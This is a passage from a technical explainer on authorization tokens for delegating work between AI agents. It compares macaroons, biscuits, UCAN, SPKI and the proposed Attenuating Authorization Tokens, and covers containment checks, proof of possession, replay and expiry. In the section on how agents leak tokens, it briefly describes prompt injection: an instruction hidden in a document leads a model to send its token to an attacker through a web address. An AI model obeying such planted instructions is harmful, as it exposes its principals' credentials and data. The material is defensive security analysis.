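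Third-party blocks can also add authority, an exception to the rule that appended blocks can only narrow a token. This works only if the verifier's own policy names the outside key. For example, if the file service's policy accepts rights signed by the payroll department's key, the department can give a token's holder access to Payroll even though the authority block does not include it.

### Who wrote a block

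An ordinary appended block doesn't identify its author. The orchestrator signed its block with S1, but S1 was a random key that came with the token, so anyone who had the token could have used it. In the Eclipse Foundation's *biscuit-auth 6.0.0* code, each block has fields for facts, rules, checks and a free-text note called "context", but not for an author. A sub-agent could write "added by the orchestrator" in the note, and nothing in the token would show that this was false.

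The company could have each agent use the third-party mechanism to sign its blocks with its own permanent key. The file service could then identify which key had signed each of those blocks. But an agent could still append an ordinary, anonymous block unless the service rejected tokens containing one.

Each block's signature is unique, which helps with cancelling tokens. The Biscuit format does not include a list of cancelled tokens, so the services around it have to keep one.

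### What the logic costs

A file service needs a logic engine to check a biscuit, whereas for a macaroon it needs a hash function and some code for its own caveats. The logic engine will evaluate facts and rules written by any agent that has held the token.

Datalog programs of this kind always finish, because a rule can only rearrange existing values, but they may take a very long time. A malicious sub-agent could append twenty facts and one rule that lists every ordered combination of five of them, repeats included. The engine would then have to derive 3.2 million facts for a single request.

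Libraries therefore set limits. According to Hackage's *Auth.Biscuit.Datalog.Executor*, an older version of the Haskell library had default limits of 1,000 facts, 100 rounds of applying rules and one millisecond. The library also has settings to refuse facts and rules in appended blocks and to block regular expressions, which are text patterns that can be slow to match. Untrusted regular expressions can be used to overload a server, according to Hackage. A file service that needs only the checks in the running example could refuse appended facts and rules without losing anything.

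The Rust library also limits rounds and time, and returns an error when the time runs out. It measures elapsed time, so a very busy server might occasionally refuse a legitimate request.

The bigger cost is probably in reviewing the checks and policies, since small mistakes can look right. Suppose the sub-agent sends one search request that covers both Project_X and Payroll, and the file service describes it with two folder facts. The orchestrator's `check if folder("Project_X")` succeeds, because one of the two facts fits. The policy matches on Project_X too, and the service searches both folders. To prevent this, the service can authorize each folder separately, or the orchestrator can write a stricter check:

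```
check all folder($f), $f == "Project_X";
```

"Check all" requires every matching fact to meet the condition, so the Payroll fact would make it fail.

Another easy mistake is to shorten the file service's policy to `allow if right($f, $op)`, which doesn't compare the token's right with the requested folder and operation. If a token had permission to read just one folder, the policy would allow any operation on any folder, unless a check stopped the request.

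Even the Eclipse Foundation's documentation contains a mistake. The text describes a check for files whose path starts with "/home/biscuit/data/", but the code next to it omits the first slash, so a service that supplied full paths would refuse every request. Somebody would soon notice this harmless mistake, but one that allows too much could go unnoticed.

One response is to let people write less Datalog. In the simplest mode of Prakash's protocol, users fill in values such as a list of tools and an expiry time, and the software generates the checks from four fixed templates. *Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) goes further and uses no policy engine. Each delegation lists what it allows, and a chain of delegations allows only what appears on every list. These lists are much easier to review, but they can't express everything a logic language can.

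The language is also still changing. In *biscuit-auth 6.0.0 release plan*, the maintainer divarvel warned that release 6.0.0 interprets Datalog text differently from earlier releases. For example, the older specification uses square brackets for a set of values, while the newer documentation uses curly ones. Existing tokens store their blocks in binary form, but a company that keeps its checks as text would need to review them before upgrading. A verifier must also refuse a block in a newer format than it supports, so an upgraded orchestrator can produce tokens that an older file service won't accept.

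According to Eclipse Biscuit's *Biscuit authentication/authorization token*, as of January 2026 the Rust, Haskell and C# libraries fully supported third-party blocks, the Python and Java libraries partly supported them, and the Go library supported neither third-party blocks nor "check all". A company with a file service written in Go would have to find another way to handle the finance manager's approval and authorize each folder separately.

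The project was also still looking for someone to audit the token's design, its cryptography and the libraries. Clever Cloud was already deploying biscuits with Apache Pulsar, a messaging system. That is useful experience, but a company may want to pay for an audit before using biscuits to protect its payroll.

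## What makes one token narrower than another

When an orchestrator with access to two folders passes on the right to read one of them, the new token is clearly narrower. But "any folder except Payroll" is not narrower than "Project_X or Payroll", because it includes every other folder the company has. A precise definition settles such cases. If C(t) is the set of requests that a token t allows, a child token is a valid attenuation of its parent when:

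```
C(child) ⊆ C(parent)
```

The requests that a child token allows must be a subset of those its parent allows. Niyikiza uses this definition for Attenuating Authorization Tokens (AATs), the format proposed in 2026 for agents that delegate work. In AATs, a request consists of a tool and its arguments, such as "read_file" with the folder "Project_X" and the name "budget.docx".

The two sets may be equal. An orchestrator can make a child with all of its own authority, for instance to move its work to another process with a different key. So the definition stops a child from exceeding its parent, but doesn't ensure that the child has only what its task needs. Some pairs of tokens have no order. For example, a token for reading Payroll is neither narrower nor broader than one for writing to Project_X.

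If every token in a chain allows only requests that its parent allows, none can allow more than the issuer's first token did. But a verifier can't compare a token with its parent by listing every request each one allows, because the number of possible file names and search queries is practically unlimited, so token designs use different shortcuts.

### Adding conditions

A macaroon's holder can only add caveats, and a request has to satisfy all of them. In the notation above, where ∩ means the requests that two sets have in common:

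```
C(child) = C(parent) ∩ {requests that satisfy the new caveat}
```

Whatever the caveat says, the result can't contain anything outside C(parent). The verifier only has to check one request against a list of conditions and never has to compare two tokens. The orchestrator could even add "folder is not Payroll" to its macaroon, which would leave only Project_X because the original limit to two folders would still apply. Checks in ordinary biscuit blocks work the same way.

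So does the current version of UCAN, short for User-Controlled Authorization Network, a token format for applications in which users control access to their own data. Each delegation is a separate signed document with a policy, a list of statements about the arguments of a later request:

```
["==", ".folder", "Project_X"]
["like", ".name", "*.docx"]
```

The asterisk stands for any text. The policy language also has "and", "or", "not" and tests that range over lists. Under the UCAN specification for requests, a request's arguments must satisfy the policies of all the delegations in the chain. Comparing two such policies could be difficult, but the verifier only has to evaluate them.

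A condition can still restrict less than its author expected. The statement `["not", ["==", ".folder", "Payroll"]]` also accepts a request with no folder argument, since a missing value isn't equal to "Payroll". If the company's search tool searches every folder when none is given, the sub-agent could find documents in Payroll, which the orchestrator meant to exclude. The sub-agent's authority would still be no broader than the orchestrator's.

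### Intersecting grants

The Simple Public Key Infrastructure (SPKI) was an earlier design for certificates that give permissions to the holder of a key. As described by Ellison (1999), in *SPKI Certificate Theory*, the verifier reduces each certificate to five items: the issuer, the subject who receives the permission, whether the subject may delegate it, the permission itself and its dates. For the management report, the company and the orchestrator would each sign one:

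```
issuer:      company
subject:     orchestrator
delegation:  yes
permission:  (files (* set Project_X Payroll) (* set read write))
ends:        17:00

issuer:      orchestrator
subject:     sub-agent
delegation:  no
permission:  (files Project_X read)
ends:        12:10
```

"(* set ...)" is a list of alternatives. The verifier can combine the two certificates because the orchestrator is the subject of one and the issuer of the other, and because the company allowed delegation. It keeps only what the two permissions have in common and the earlier of the two end times. The result is a single grant from the company that lets the sub-agent read Project_X until 12:10.

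If the orchestrator had granted reading and deleting until 18:00, the result would be reading until 17:00, because SPKI reduces an excessive grant to what all the grants in the chain have in common. It rejects the chain only if they have nothing in common.

Bandmann and Dam state in *A Note On SPKI's Authorisation Syntax* that one permission is contained in another exactly when intersecting the two gives back the first. A program that computes intersections can therefore also test containment, but the obvious method is slow for large sets because the work can grow with the square of their size.

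Bandmann and Dam also devised a faster containment test, which had trouble with permissions that meant the same thing but looked different:

```
(files (* set Project_X Payroll))
(* set (files Project_X) (files Payroll))
```

The test recognizes that the lower permission is within the upper one, but not the reverse. It is sound, meaning that it never accepts a permission that is too broad, but it rejects some that are narrow enough. Bandmann and Dam solved this by requiring every list inside a set to have a different label, which rules out the lower version because both of its lists start with "files". With that restriction, the test always gave the right answer, and authorization decisions took nearly linear time.

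### Restating the authority

A child token can also contain a complete new list of what it allows, as UCAN tokens did before version 1.0. Zelenka, Holmgren and colleagues called this list "a positive assertion of rights". The service compared the rights claimed in one token with those granted by the token offered as proof, as Storacha, a storage service built on UCAN, describes in its documentation.

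In the older UCAN, adding a caveat to a permission could widen it, because a request needed to satisfy only one of the permission's caveats. For example, a token might allow its holder to update a blog post if it was a draft. Adding a second caveat for published posts on Mondays would let the holder update those too, so the service had to reject the new token unless its parent token already allowed those updates.

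AATs also restate authority. The designs respond differently if, for example, the orchestrator tries to give the sub-agent access to both Project_X and Legal, a folder the orchestrator can't open.

| Design | What the verifier does | What the sub-agent can open |
|---|---|---|
| Macaroons, biscuits, current UCAN | Checks the request against every condition | Project_X |
| SPKI | Intersects the grants | Project_X |
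| AATs, older UCAN | Compares the child with its parent | Nothing, because the token is invalid |

Rejection brings the mistake, or the attack, to someone's attention. It also stops the sub-agent from doing the legitimate part of its job.

### Who signed an AAT, and how deep the chain goes

An AAT is a signed piece of structured text in JSON Web Token format, which many web services already use. The sub-agent presents its own token together with those above it in the chain. In the running example, it would have two:

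| | Orchestrator's AAT | Sub-agent's AAT |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Issuer | Orchestrator |
| Holder's public key | Orchestrator's | Sub-agent's |
| Depth | 0 | 1 |
| Maximum depth | 2 | 1 |
| Ends | 17:00 | 12:10 |
| read_file | folder: Project_X or Payroll; name: anything | folder: Project_X; name: anything |
| write_file | folder: Project_X or Payroll; name: anything; text: anything | Not listed |

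The draft has six rules for a valid chain, I1 to I6. I3 stops a child token from expiring after its parent, and I5 and I6 help prevent misuse of copied tokens.

Under rule I1, the verifier checks the signature on the orchestrator's token with the issuer's public key, which it already has. It then checks the signature on the sub-agent's token with the orchestrator's public key, which is in the orchestrator's token. The sub-agent's token must also identify its signer by a hash of the signer's key. The chain therefore records which holder's key made each narrower token, which macaroons and ordinary biscuit blocks do not. The company still needs its own records to connect a key to a particular agent or person.

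I2 limits the number of hand-overs. Each child token's depth is exactly one more than its parent's, and a holder can lower the maximum depth but not raise it. The company set a maximum of 2, which would have let the sub-agent hand work to one more level of agents. The orchestrator lowered it to 1, so the sub-agent can't create child tokens. SPKI had only a yes-or-no setting for delegation.

A limit protects verifiers from processing extremely long chains and reduces the number of agents whose decisions the company has to trust. Niyikiza points out that a compromised agent in the middle of a chain can narrow a token in a way that helps an attacker. For example, it could restrict the summarizing agent to a single misleading document, and the resulting token would pass every check. But if the limit is too low, agents may use broader tokens because they can't make narrower ones. I2 also doesn't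 limit the number of children at each level, so an orchestrator could still start a thousand sub-agents.

### The containment test

Rule I4 requires C(child) ⊆ C(parent), and the verifier applies it to every neighbouring pair of tokens. Suppose the sub-agent could delegate and created a child token that could read Payroll. Comparing only the last token with the first would miss the problem, because the child would be within the company's original grant but would exceed the sub-agent's own token. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) also requires a check of every link, for a different proposed format.

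The verifier first confirms that the parent lists every tool the child lists. It compares names character by character, so "read_file" and "Read_File" are different tools. Then it compares the conditions on each argument:

| Parent's condition | Child it accepts | Child it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly Project_X | Exactly Project_X | Exactly Payroll |
| From 1 to 100 | From 1 to 50 | At least 1, with no maximum |
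| One of Project_X, Payroll | Exactly Project_X | One of Project_X, Legal |
| Anything except Payroll | Anything except Payroll and Legal | Anything except Legal |
| List must include "audit" | List must include "audit" and "finance" | List must include "finance" |
| List may include only "docx" and "pdf" | List may include only "pdf" | List may include only "pdf" and "csv" |
| Anything | Any recognized condition | None |

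A child token can remove values from a list of allowed ones, or add values to a list of excluded ones. For ranges, it can change "up to and including 100" to "below 100", but not the reverse.

The rules needlessly reject some child tokens that are narrower than their parents. If a parent allows any folder except Payroll, a child that allows only Project_X is narrower, but the rules don't accept this combination of condition types. An orchestrator with such a parent token could exclude more folders but couldn't limit a child to a single folder. The issuer can avoid this by putting the exclusion inside an "all" condition, a list of conditions that must all hold, because a child can add items to that list.

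The opposite combination would be dangerous. If the parent allows Project_X or Payroll and the child allows anything except Payroll, the child would also allow Legal, so the verifier has to reject it. A macaroon's holder can safely add the same condition because the parent's limit stays in force. With an AAT, the verifier checks the request's arguments only against the last token, so it relies on the containment test to have rejected any token that allows more than its parent.

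For an "all" condition, each item in the parent's list must have its own match in the child's list. Suppose the parent requires a number to be at most 100 and at most 50, while the child requires at most 50 and at most 80. If a program first matches the parent's "at most 100" with the child's "at most 50", only "at most 80" is left to match the parent's "at most 50", which fails. The program has to go back and try the other pairing, which works. Because one child item can't match two parent items, the rules reject a child with the single range 10 to 50 if its parent lists "at least 1" and "at most 100" separately.

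For an "any" condition, where one item is enough, a child token can remove alternatives but not add them, and it must keep at least one because an empty list could remove the restriction. In UCAN's policy language, for example, an empty "or" counts as true. This does not widen the child's authority in UCAN, because the parent's policy still applies. But in a format where the child token restates its authority, a verifier that treated an empty list as true would let the child use any value.

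### When an extra condition makes a token invalid

Suppose the company has a search tool that takes a folder, a query and, optionally, a limit on the number of results. The orchestrator's AAT restricts the folder to Project_X or Payroll and allows any query. The orchestrator wants the sub-agent to get no more than 20 results at a time, so it adds a condition on the limit to the child token. The verifier rejects the child token, even though the added condition seems to make it narrower.

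This happens because AATs are "closed-world". Once a token has a condition on any of a tool's arguments, a request must include every argument the token names and no others.

| Search of Project_X with | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Folder and query | Allows | Refuses, because the limit is missing |
| Folder, query and a limit of 20 | Refuses, because it doesn't name a limit | Allows |

No request satisfies both tokens, so the child permits only requests that its parent does not. Dropping a condition causes the same problem. A child therefore has to name exactly the same arguments as its parent.

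The issuer can solve this by including the limit in the first token and setting it to a wildcard, which accepts any value. The orchestrator can then replace the wildcard with a maximum of 20. But every search will then need a limit, including the orchestrator's own, because the basic format has no way to mark an argument as optional.

The rule is different if the parent token has no conditions on a tool. The parent then allows any arguments, and a child token can add any conditions. An open permission can therefore be easier to narrow than a slightly restricted one, which might tempt issuers to leave permissions open. In SPKI, by contrast, adding an item to a permission always restricts it. For example, `(files Project_X)` allows every operation on the folder, and adding "read" limits it to reading.

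The closed-world rule protects against changes to a tool. If its developers later add an "include_deleted" argument, existing tokens with conditions on that tool won't authorize requests that use it. Macaroons issued before a service gains a new operation have no such built-in protection.

### Patterns, file paths and policies

Niyikiza left patterns, file paths and policy languages out of the core set of conditions. These are easy enough to apply to one request but harder to compare.

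A program can quickly tell whether "q3-report.docx" matches the pattern "\*report\*". To test containment, it has to check whether every possible name that matches the child's pattern also matches the parent's. The pattern "q3-\*" isn't within "\*report\*", even if every current file that starts with "q3-" has "report" in its name, because someone could later add "q3-salaries.docx". Regular expressions are more powerful patterns. A general containment test exists for basic regular expressions, but it can take exponential time, and some features that programming languages have added make a general test impossible.

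File paths are hard to compare because different text can lead to the same place. "/data/Project_X/../Payroll" begins with "/data/Project_X", but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so it leads to Payroll. "/data/Project_X_old" also starts with the same characters but is a separate folder. The AAT draft gives an example of a condition type that handles both cases by resolving the dots first and then comparing whole folder names. It would still miss a shortcut inside Project_X that pointed to Payroll. The file tool would have to catch that, since only it can determine where a path really goes.

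Policies written in general policy languages are even harder to compare. No program can decide in every case whether one set of Datalog rules is contained in another. Biscuit's language is based on Datalog, but Biscuit never needs to test containment. An AAT extension based on a policy language would need a containment test that always finishes, is sound, and gives the same answer in every implementation. The test could reject some valid children, as Bandmann and Dam's did. Niyikiza mentions Cedar, a policy language designed for automatic analysis, as a possible basis but doesn't define an extension for it.

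Some comparisons depend on what a service's operations mean. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, describe a travel agent with a $5,000 budget that gives a flight-booking agent $1,500. Any verifier can compare those numbers. The flight agent also gets permission to hold seats, which in their example lets it search for flights too. But a verifier can't know this without knowing the airline's system. Subramanian and Sengupta call the test "domain-specific" in a footnote and don't explain it further.

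### Conditions the verifier doesn't recognize

The safe response to an unknown condition type is to refuse the request, as with an unfamiliar caveat on a macaroon, and the AAT draft requires this. A file service that doesn't recognize the type can't tell whether the request meets the condition or whether the child token stays within its parent's authority. The rule applies even to officially registered types, because a service doesn't have to support them all.

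In practice, a company can use a new condition type only after updating every service that might receive it. UCAN is somewhat more lenient, since a service shouldn't reject a token's other capabilities just because it doesn't understand an irrelevant one.

The one exception in AATs, which programmers could overlook, is that verifiers must ignore unfamiliar fields at the top level of a token, where companies can put things like tracking numbers. If the orchestrator put "max_files: 5" there instead of among the conditions for a tool, the file service would accept the token and ignore the limit.

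### How far the rules have been checked

In March 2026, Niyikiza described the narrowing of AATs as "cryptographically enforced". The June version lists "verifiable attenuation" as a goal, which is more accurate. Signatures show whose keys signed the tokens in a chain, but an orchestrator can validly sign a child token that is much too broad, and only the containment test will reject it.

Niyikiza calls I4 "novel", while the other rules rely on well-established methods. There are nine core condition types, so implementers must test 81 combinations of parent and child. The June draft reported work on formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to look for errors in the rules. Part of that work was bounded model checking, which searches every case up to a chosen size and had found no counterexamples with up to 8 constraints and 8 values.

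That is encouraging, since many logical mistakes show up in small examples, but the search would have missed an error that needed nine values. The verification was still unfinished in June. It also covers only the rules as written, and a company's own verifier could have bugs in how it implements them. Tenuo, the company Niyikiza works for, tests its implementation with many generated cases, and the draft encourages others to publish independent analyses.

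The June draft was still the latest version in early December 2026 and was due to expire on 17 December. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that Niyikiza submitted as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Its rules may still change. The IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a September draft with its own containment rules, is intended to converge with AATs.

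### Easy to read, harder to get right

Tokens are much easier to review when each one restates the authority it grants. The sub-agent's biscuit still lists the orchestrator's right to read Payroll, but its AAT lists only what the sub-agent itself can do. After an incident, an auditor could read that one token to see what the sub-agent had access to, provided the verifier had checked the chain correctly.

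One drawback of AATs is their size. A typical AAT is 1 to 4 kilobytes, compared with 385 bytes for the narrowed biscuit in the Eclipse Foundation's example. A chain of two or more AATs is often too big for the headers of a web request, where tokens usually go, so Niyikiza recommends sending it in the body.

The bigger drawback is that AATs depend on one complicated test. If an AAT verifier wrongly accepts a child token that includes Legal, it will open that folder, even though neither the orchestrator nor the company's original token allowed it. With macaroons, the other caveats still apply when the code for one caveat has a bug.

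A cautious company could combine the two approaches by having its verifier test containment and then check each request against every token in the chain, as UCAN does with its policies. This would never block a legitimate request, because anything a valid child allows is also allowed by every token above it. It would take slightly longer, but it would stop the request for Legal even if the containment test had wrongly accepted the child token. The AAT draft neither requires nor forbids this extra check.

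## Stolen and replayed tokens

Narrowing a token limits what it allows but not who can use it. Macaroons and biscuits are bearer tokens, so anyone who copies the sub-agent's token at 12:03 can read Project_X until 12:10. Someone who copies the orchestrator's token can read and overwrite both folders until 17:00.

Each AAT specifies its holder's public key, and whoever presents the token has to show control of the matching private key. This requirement, called proof of possession, means that a copy of the token isn't enough to use it.

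### How agents leak tokens

Bearer tokens were leaking long before AI agents existed. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues) mentions Heartbleed, a bug that let attackers read the memory of web servers, and a theft of OAuth tokens that two outside companies used to connect to GitHub.

Tokens can leak in more places when agents use them. Niyikiza points out that agents' tokens pass through tool results, messages between agents, and model context (the text a model works from), all of which other components can observe. If the orchestrator includes the sub-agent's macaroon in its written instructions, an instruction hidden in one of the documents could get the model to send the macaroon to an attacker by fetching a web address that contains it. The macaroon might also end up in a log of the conversation. Agents make many requests with nobody watching,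 so a thief's requests may not stand out.

Developers can avoid some of this by keeping the token in the software around the model. The model chooses a tool, and the software attaches the token to the request. The IETF draft *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (July 2026) aims to keep the underlying OAuth tokens away from agents altogether.

Any service that receives a bearer token can leak it. Limiting each token to one service would contain the damage, but Fett and colleagues say this has proved "prohibitively cumbersome" for many deployments.

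### Signing each request

AAT rule I6 requires a new proof for every tool call. In the running example, the sub-agent generates a key pair, keeps the private key and gives the public key to the orchestrator, which writes it into the sub-agent's token. To open a document, the sub-agent signs a short statement with its private key:

```
identifier:  c41f09 (random, new for each request)
time:        12:04:10
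token:       identifier of the sub-agent's AAT
tool:        read_file
arguments:   folder = Project_X, name = budget.docx
verifier:    files.example.com (optional)
```

It sends this proof with the request and the chain of tokens. The file service checks the chain first, because the proof is useless if the chain is invalid. It then checks the proof's signature with the public key in the last token and compares the tool and arguments in the proof with those in the request.

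Someone who copies only the tokens can't sign a proof. If they also copy this proof, they can't use it to open a different document, because the signature covers the document's name.

The arguments have to match exactly, but two programs may list the same arguments in different orders, or one may write "1.0" where the other writes "1". So the sub-agent and the file service each convert the arguments to a standard form before signing or comparing them.

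Unlike a biscuit, an AAT must never contain a private key. This makes delegating work slightly harder, since the orchestrator needs the sub-agent's public key before it can make the token. With a macaroon or biscuit, it could make the token before the sub-agent had started.

Anyone who copies an AAT can still read it, because signing doesn't hide the contents. Somebody who found the orchestrator's AAT in an old log couldn't open Payroll with it, but would learn that the folder existed and which key had access. Niyikiza therefore recommends protecting stored tokens as sensitive data.

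### What DPoP signs

OAuth has had a standard for proof of possession since 2023. In DPoP, the client also signs a statement for each request, but the statement covers different things:

| | DPoP proof | AAT proof |
|---|---|---|
| Action | HTTP method, such as GET or POST | Tool name |
| Destination | Web address, without the query after "?" | Name of the verifier (optional) |
| Arguments | Not covered | All of them |
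| Token | Hash of the access token | Identifier of the last token in the chain |
| Time and unique identifier | Yes | Yes |
| Value chosen by the server | Optional | Not in the basic format |

Suppose the file service receives every tool call as a POST request to the same address, with the tool's name and arguments in the body. A DPoP proof doesn't cover the body. If an orchestrator's access token allowed writing, a thief who had copied the token and the proof for a request to read budget.docx could change the body and overwrite the document instead.

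Fett and colleagues deliberately left the request body out of the signature. Different programs can write the same web request in many ways, which makes signatures over whole requests fragile, and an encrypted connection already protects the body in transit. That protection is often enough, but an agent's requests may pass through gateways that decrypt them, and in that case the narrower AAT proof is safer.

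DPoP involves one client and one server, with no delegation chain, and it doesn't change what a token allows. Other formats can add the chain. For example, the IETF draft *Agent Delegation Chain* ties each token to its holder's key, as AATs do, but uses DPoP to prove possession of that key.

DPoP also works only over HTTP, the protocol of the web. In *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession*, Ambekar (2026) proposes a way to use key-bound tokens over other connections, including MCP and the messaging system Kafka.

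### Sending the same proof twice

A thief who has copied the tokens and a proof can send them again unchanged, which is called a replay. To limit this, the file service rejects a proof if its timestamp is too far from the service's own clock. The AAT draft recommends a tolerance of 30 seconds either way.

This leaves a window of about 60 seconds. If the sub-agent's clock is 30 seconds fast, a proof it makes at 12:04:00 is stamped 12:04:30, and the file service accepts it until 12:05:00. If both clocks are right, the proof lasts only 30 seconds. Niyikiza suggests a tolerance of 5 to 10 seconds for cloud servers with reliably synchronized clocks, and advises against more than 60.

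Even a few seconds is enough time for a program to repeat a request. If the company had a payment tool, a thief could replay a payment request and pay the same bill twice. A replayed request to overwrite a document could undo a correction that somebody had just made.

The AAT draft therefore has a stricter rule for actions that are irreversible or have other significant side effects. The verifier must record the identifier of each proof it accepts and reject any proof whose identifier it has already seen. The record can stay short because the verifier can delete an identifier once its proof is too old to pass the time check.

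The draft allows a verifier to rely on the time limit alone for read requests, on the grounds that repeating them is harmless. Repeating a read request doesn't alter the document, but a thief who replays a request to read a salary file may receive the salaries. A company would be wise to record identifiers for sensitive read requests too.

If several servers accept the same proofs, they need a shared record of used proofs. Fett and colleagues note that this isn't always feasible, for instance when the servers behind one address have no shared storage. So although a verifier can check a chain of AATs offline, it may need a network connection to prevent replays. Niyikiza leaves the design of the shared record to each company.

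The record also doesn't stop an agent from repeating its own action. If the reply to a payment request gets lost, the agent may retry with a new proof, which will have a new identifier. Niyikiza recommends further protection within the application for high-value operations. For example, the payment service could reject a second payment for the same invoice number.

### The wrong server

Suppose the company has a test file service and a live one, and both accept the same tokens. An agent overwrites a document on the test service. An intruder there copies the request and sends it to the live service within a minute. The tool and arguments match, and the proof is recent. Unless the two services share a record of proof identifiers, the live service can't detect the replay and overwrites the real document.

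Naming the verifier in the proof prevents this, because the live service would reject a proof made for the test service. In AATs this field is optional unless a company configures its verifiers to require it. Niyikiza recommends requiring it wherever more than one verifier could accept the same chain. DPoP proofs always include the verifier's address.

### The wrong task

A thief or a dishonest sub-agent might also try to attach a token to a different parent. The AAT draft's example has two parent tokens, A and B, issued to the same key for different tasks. The holder makes a child token, C, from A. Someone then presents C together with B.

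In the running example, A could be the orchestrator's token for the management report and B its token for an audit that also needs Project_X. The sub-agent's token, C, was issued under A for the report. But the orchestrator used the same key for both jobs, so C's signature is also valid under B. If B allows everything C allows, lasts at least as long and has the right depth, a chain that places C under B passes rules I1 to I4.

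If the company cancelled the report's token at 12:05, the sub-agent could keep reading until 12:10 by presenting its own token as part of the audit, though it wouldn't gain access to any more files. The company's records would also show the wrong task, and an approval given for the audit might appear to cover the report.

Rule I5 prevents this with a hash of the parent token:

```
parent hash in C = SHA-256(signed contents of A)
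```

SHA-256 is a standard hash function that needs no key. The file service hashes the parent it received and compares the result with the hash in C. B has different contents, so its hash doesn't match. The sub-agent can't replace the hash in C, because the orchestrator's signature covers it.

I1 would give much the same protection if the orchestrator used a new key for every task, since C's signature wouldn't be valid under B. But I5 works even when developers reuse keys, as many probably do.

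### Madden's objection

Niyikiza announced the June draft on the OAuth mailing list, and Madden (2026), who had earlier proposed using macaroons with OAuth, replied the same day. Madden liked the idea but asked why Niyikiza hadn't simply used macaroons.

Madden's main objection was that AATs lack "backtracking resistance". Adding a caveat to a macaroon replaces the earlier tag, so the recipient can't recover the wider token. Making a child AAT leaves the parent intact and valid. The last token in the chain required a proof, but as far as Madden could tell, the tokens above it did not. An agent at the end of the chain might therefore be able to send a parent token back to the orchestrator and claim the parent's authority.

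The sub-agent has the parent token because it has to present the whole chain, and that token includes permission to write to Payroll.

Niyikiza (2026) answered that the parent token stays valid on purpose. An orchestrator often makes several narrower tokens for different sub-agents and still needs its own authority to use tools or delegate more work. Every AAT names a key, including those in the middle of a chain, so a sub-agent couldn't use the orchestrator's token without the orchestrator's private key. Niyikiza agreed that the draft should make this clearer.

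As for macaroons, Niyikiza wanted tokens that could cross organizational boundaries, where the verifier often wouldn't be the issuer and shouldn't need to share a secret with it or call it. Niyikiza conceded that AATs don't have the backtracking property and promised to add the comparison to the draft.

Niyikiza's answer works for the management report. With macaroons, the orchestrator would also keep its wider token, but it would have to send the secret tag that protects that token to the file service with every request. The private key that protects an AAT never has to leave the orchestrator.

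The answer depends on two conditions, though. One is that whoever receives a token also demands a proof. Verifiers have to demand one, but in Madden's example the token goes to another agent, the orchestrator. If the orchestrator accepted a token as evidence of authority without a proof, the sub-agent could fool it.

Niyikiza states the other condition, that agents don't share private keys when they delegate. A developer might run the orchestrator and fifty sub-agents in one program with a single key, because that is easier to set up. Each sub-agent would then have the orchestrator's token and the key to use it, so narrowing the sub-agent's own token wouldn't limit what it could do. The June draft recommends separate keys for agents that plan and agents that use tools, but a verifier doesn't check which role an agent has.

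In November, people on the IETF list discussed the announcement of version 02 of the AAT draft, and Niyikiza had arranged a side meeting about AATs at the IETF's San Francisco meeting.

### When a thief gets the key

How much a thief can do depends on what else was stolen with the token:

| The thief has | Macaroon or biscuit | OAuth token with DPoP | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token | Can use it fully | Can't use it | Can't use it, but can read what it allows |
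| The token and one proof | No proof needed | Can repeat a request to the same address, perhaps with a different body | Can repeat the same call with the same arguments |
| The private key alone | No separate key needed | Can't use it without the token | Can't use it without the tokens |
| The token and the key | Can use it fully | Can use it fully | Can use it fully, and may be able to make child tokens |

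"Fully" means within the token's limits and until it expires or the company cancels it. A verifier that records identifiers can also block a repeated proof for an AAT or a DPoP token.

The third row is not very reassuring for AATs. The orchestrator's token goes to all of its sub-agents and to every service they use, so a thief who had the orchestrator's private key could look for the token in many places.

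The thief could then make child tokens for their own keys, if the maximum depth allowed it. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, July 2026), a similar proposal, also uses one key both to prove possession and to sign tokens for others. In both designs, moving the orchestrator to a new key after a theft wouldn't by itself cancel the tokens the thief had already made.

A company can keep private keys in a hardware module that signs data without revealing the key. An intruder then can't copy the key, but Fett and colleagues warn that hostile code in the client can still have the module sign requests for as long as the client is online. Similarly, if a hidden instruction misleads the sub-agent into requesting the wrong document in Project_X, the sub-agent's software will sign a valid proof, and only the limits in the token can stop the request.

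An intruder can also prepare proofs in advance. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who makes proofs with future timestamps on a work computer, then copies them to another machine to get around the bank's audit controls. To prevent this, a DPoP server can optionally require clients to include in their proofs a nonce, an unpredictable value that the server chooses. The server changes the nonce regularly, so proofs prepared too far ahead won't work.

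The June AAT draft has no such value. It requires each proof to contain the time it was actually created, but a verifier can't tell whether the stated time is true. Someone who controlled the orchestrator for a few seconds at noon could sign dozens of requests to read Payroll, each with a different time that afternoon. The intruder would have to choose the documents in advance, but could use the proofs from another computer until the token expired at 17:00.

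## Expiry, revocation and spending limits

An intruder who has prepared proofs in advance can use them only until 17:00, when the orchestrator's token expires. The file service can enforce that deadline with just the token and a clock. But if the company wants to cancel the token at 12:05, or stop an agent once it has spent five dollars, the verifier needs information that isn't in the token, namely whether the token has been cancelled or how much the agent has already spent. Someone has to store that information and get it to every verifier that needs it.

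### Deadlines

AAT rule I3 covers time. For each token in a chain and its parent, the verifier checks that:

```
child ends     ≤  parent ends
child ends     >  now
child ends     >  child issued
child issued   ≥  parent issued
child issued   ≤  now + 30 seconds
child ends     ≤  child issued + 90 days
```

The orchestrator's token expires at 17:00, so every token made from it must expire by then, including any that a thief makes with the orchestrator's key. If the orchestrator mistakenly sets the sub-agent's token to expire at 18:00, the file service rejects that token even at noon, whereas a macaroon with the same mistake would work until 17:00.

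The 30 seconds and the 90 days are recommended values that operators can change. Niyikiza intends the 90 days as an upper bound and advises much shorter lifetimes in practice. In the draft's example, the first token lasts an hour and its child token lasts half an hour.

The 30-second tolerance allows for clocks that run fast. If the orchestrator's clock is ten seconds ahead, a token it makes at noon has an issue time of 12:00:10, and without the tolerance the file service would reject it until 12:00:10. A slow clock can cause a different problem. If the orchestrator's clock is ten seconds behind the issuer's, a child token it makes three seconds after receiving its own appears seven seconds older than its parent, and the verifier rejects the chain. Niyikiza treats this as a sign of forgery or clock manipulation, but ordinary clock drift could cause it too. The orchestrator's software can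 avoid the problem by never writing an issue time earlier than the parent's.

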